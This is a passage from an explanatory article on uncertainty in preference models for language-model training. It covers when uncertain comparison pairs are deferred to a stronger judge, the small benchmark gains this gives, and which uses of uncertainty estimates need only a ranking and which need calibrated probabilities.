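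Deferring uncertain pairs also doesn't correct the mistakes a preference model makes with low uncertainty. On RewardBench's safety questions, deferring the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, while deferring pairs at random raised it to 91.6%. Many of the safety errors must have been on pairs where the model's uncertainty was too low to trigger deferral.

Xu, Lu and colleagues then used the combined system to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge based on uncertainty raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random deferral. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, the win rate rose from 25.4% to 26.5%, compared with 26.0% for random deferral. All the differences favour deferral by uncertainty, but they are small and the paper gives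 no error bars for them.

Xu, Lu and colleagues use only the part of the uncertainty that more data could reduce to decide when to consult a stronger judge, because the judge can add little when plenty of labels already show that two answers are nearly equal. But they then treat the judge's verdict as nearly certain, which turns even a slight preference into a large difference in reward. The judge can express doubt only by calling the answers tied.

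They suggest using people instead of the model judge, but did not test this. One person's label on an uncertain pair would be weak evidence of which response is preferred, since a single label from a 60–40 preference points the wrong way 40% of the time. The label would be most useful as added training data.

### When a ranking is enough

Deferring the most uncertain 10% of pairs requires only a ranking by σ, as does choosing the pair with the largest σ for the next comparison. Doubling or squaring every σ would leave both selections unchanged, but other uses depend on more than the ranking.

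| Use | What the uncertainty estimate must provide |
|---|---|
| Send a fixed share of pairs to a judge | A good ranking |
| Choose the most uncertain pair for labelling | A good ranking |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward | Values roughly proportional to the likely error, plus a tuned multiplier |
| Send every pair whose predicted winner has more than a 5% chance of being wrong | Calibrated probabilities |
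| Choose n by a lower bound on average improvement | A valid bound for each n considered |
| Guarantee that an accepted answer beats the reference | Valid lower bounds for all candidates at once |

A penalty falls in between because it trades reward against uncertainty. Doubling every σ is harmless if the developer halves the multiplier, but squaring every σ can change which answer scores highest. Tuning the multiplier requires a measure of true quality. Yu and colleagues had the correct answers to maths problems, and found that moderate to strong penalties worked about equally well. For open-ended answers, a developer would have to buy new human labels for the answers the penalised system selects, and buy more as training changes those answers.
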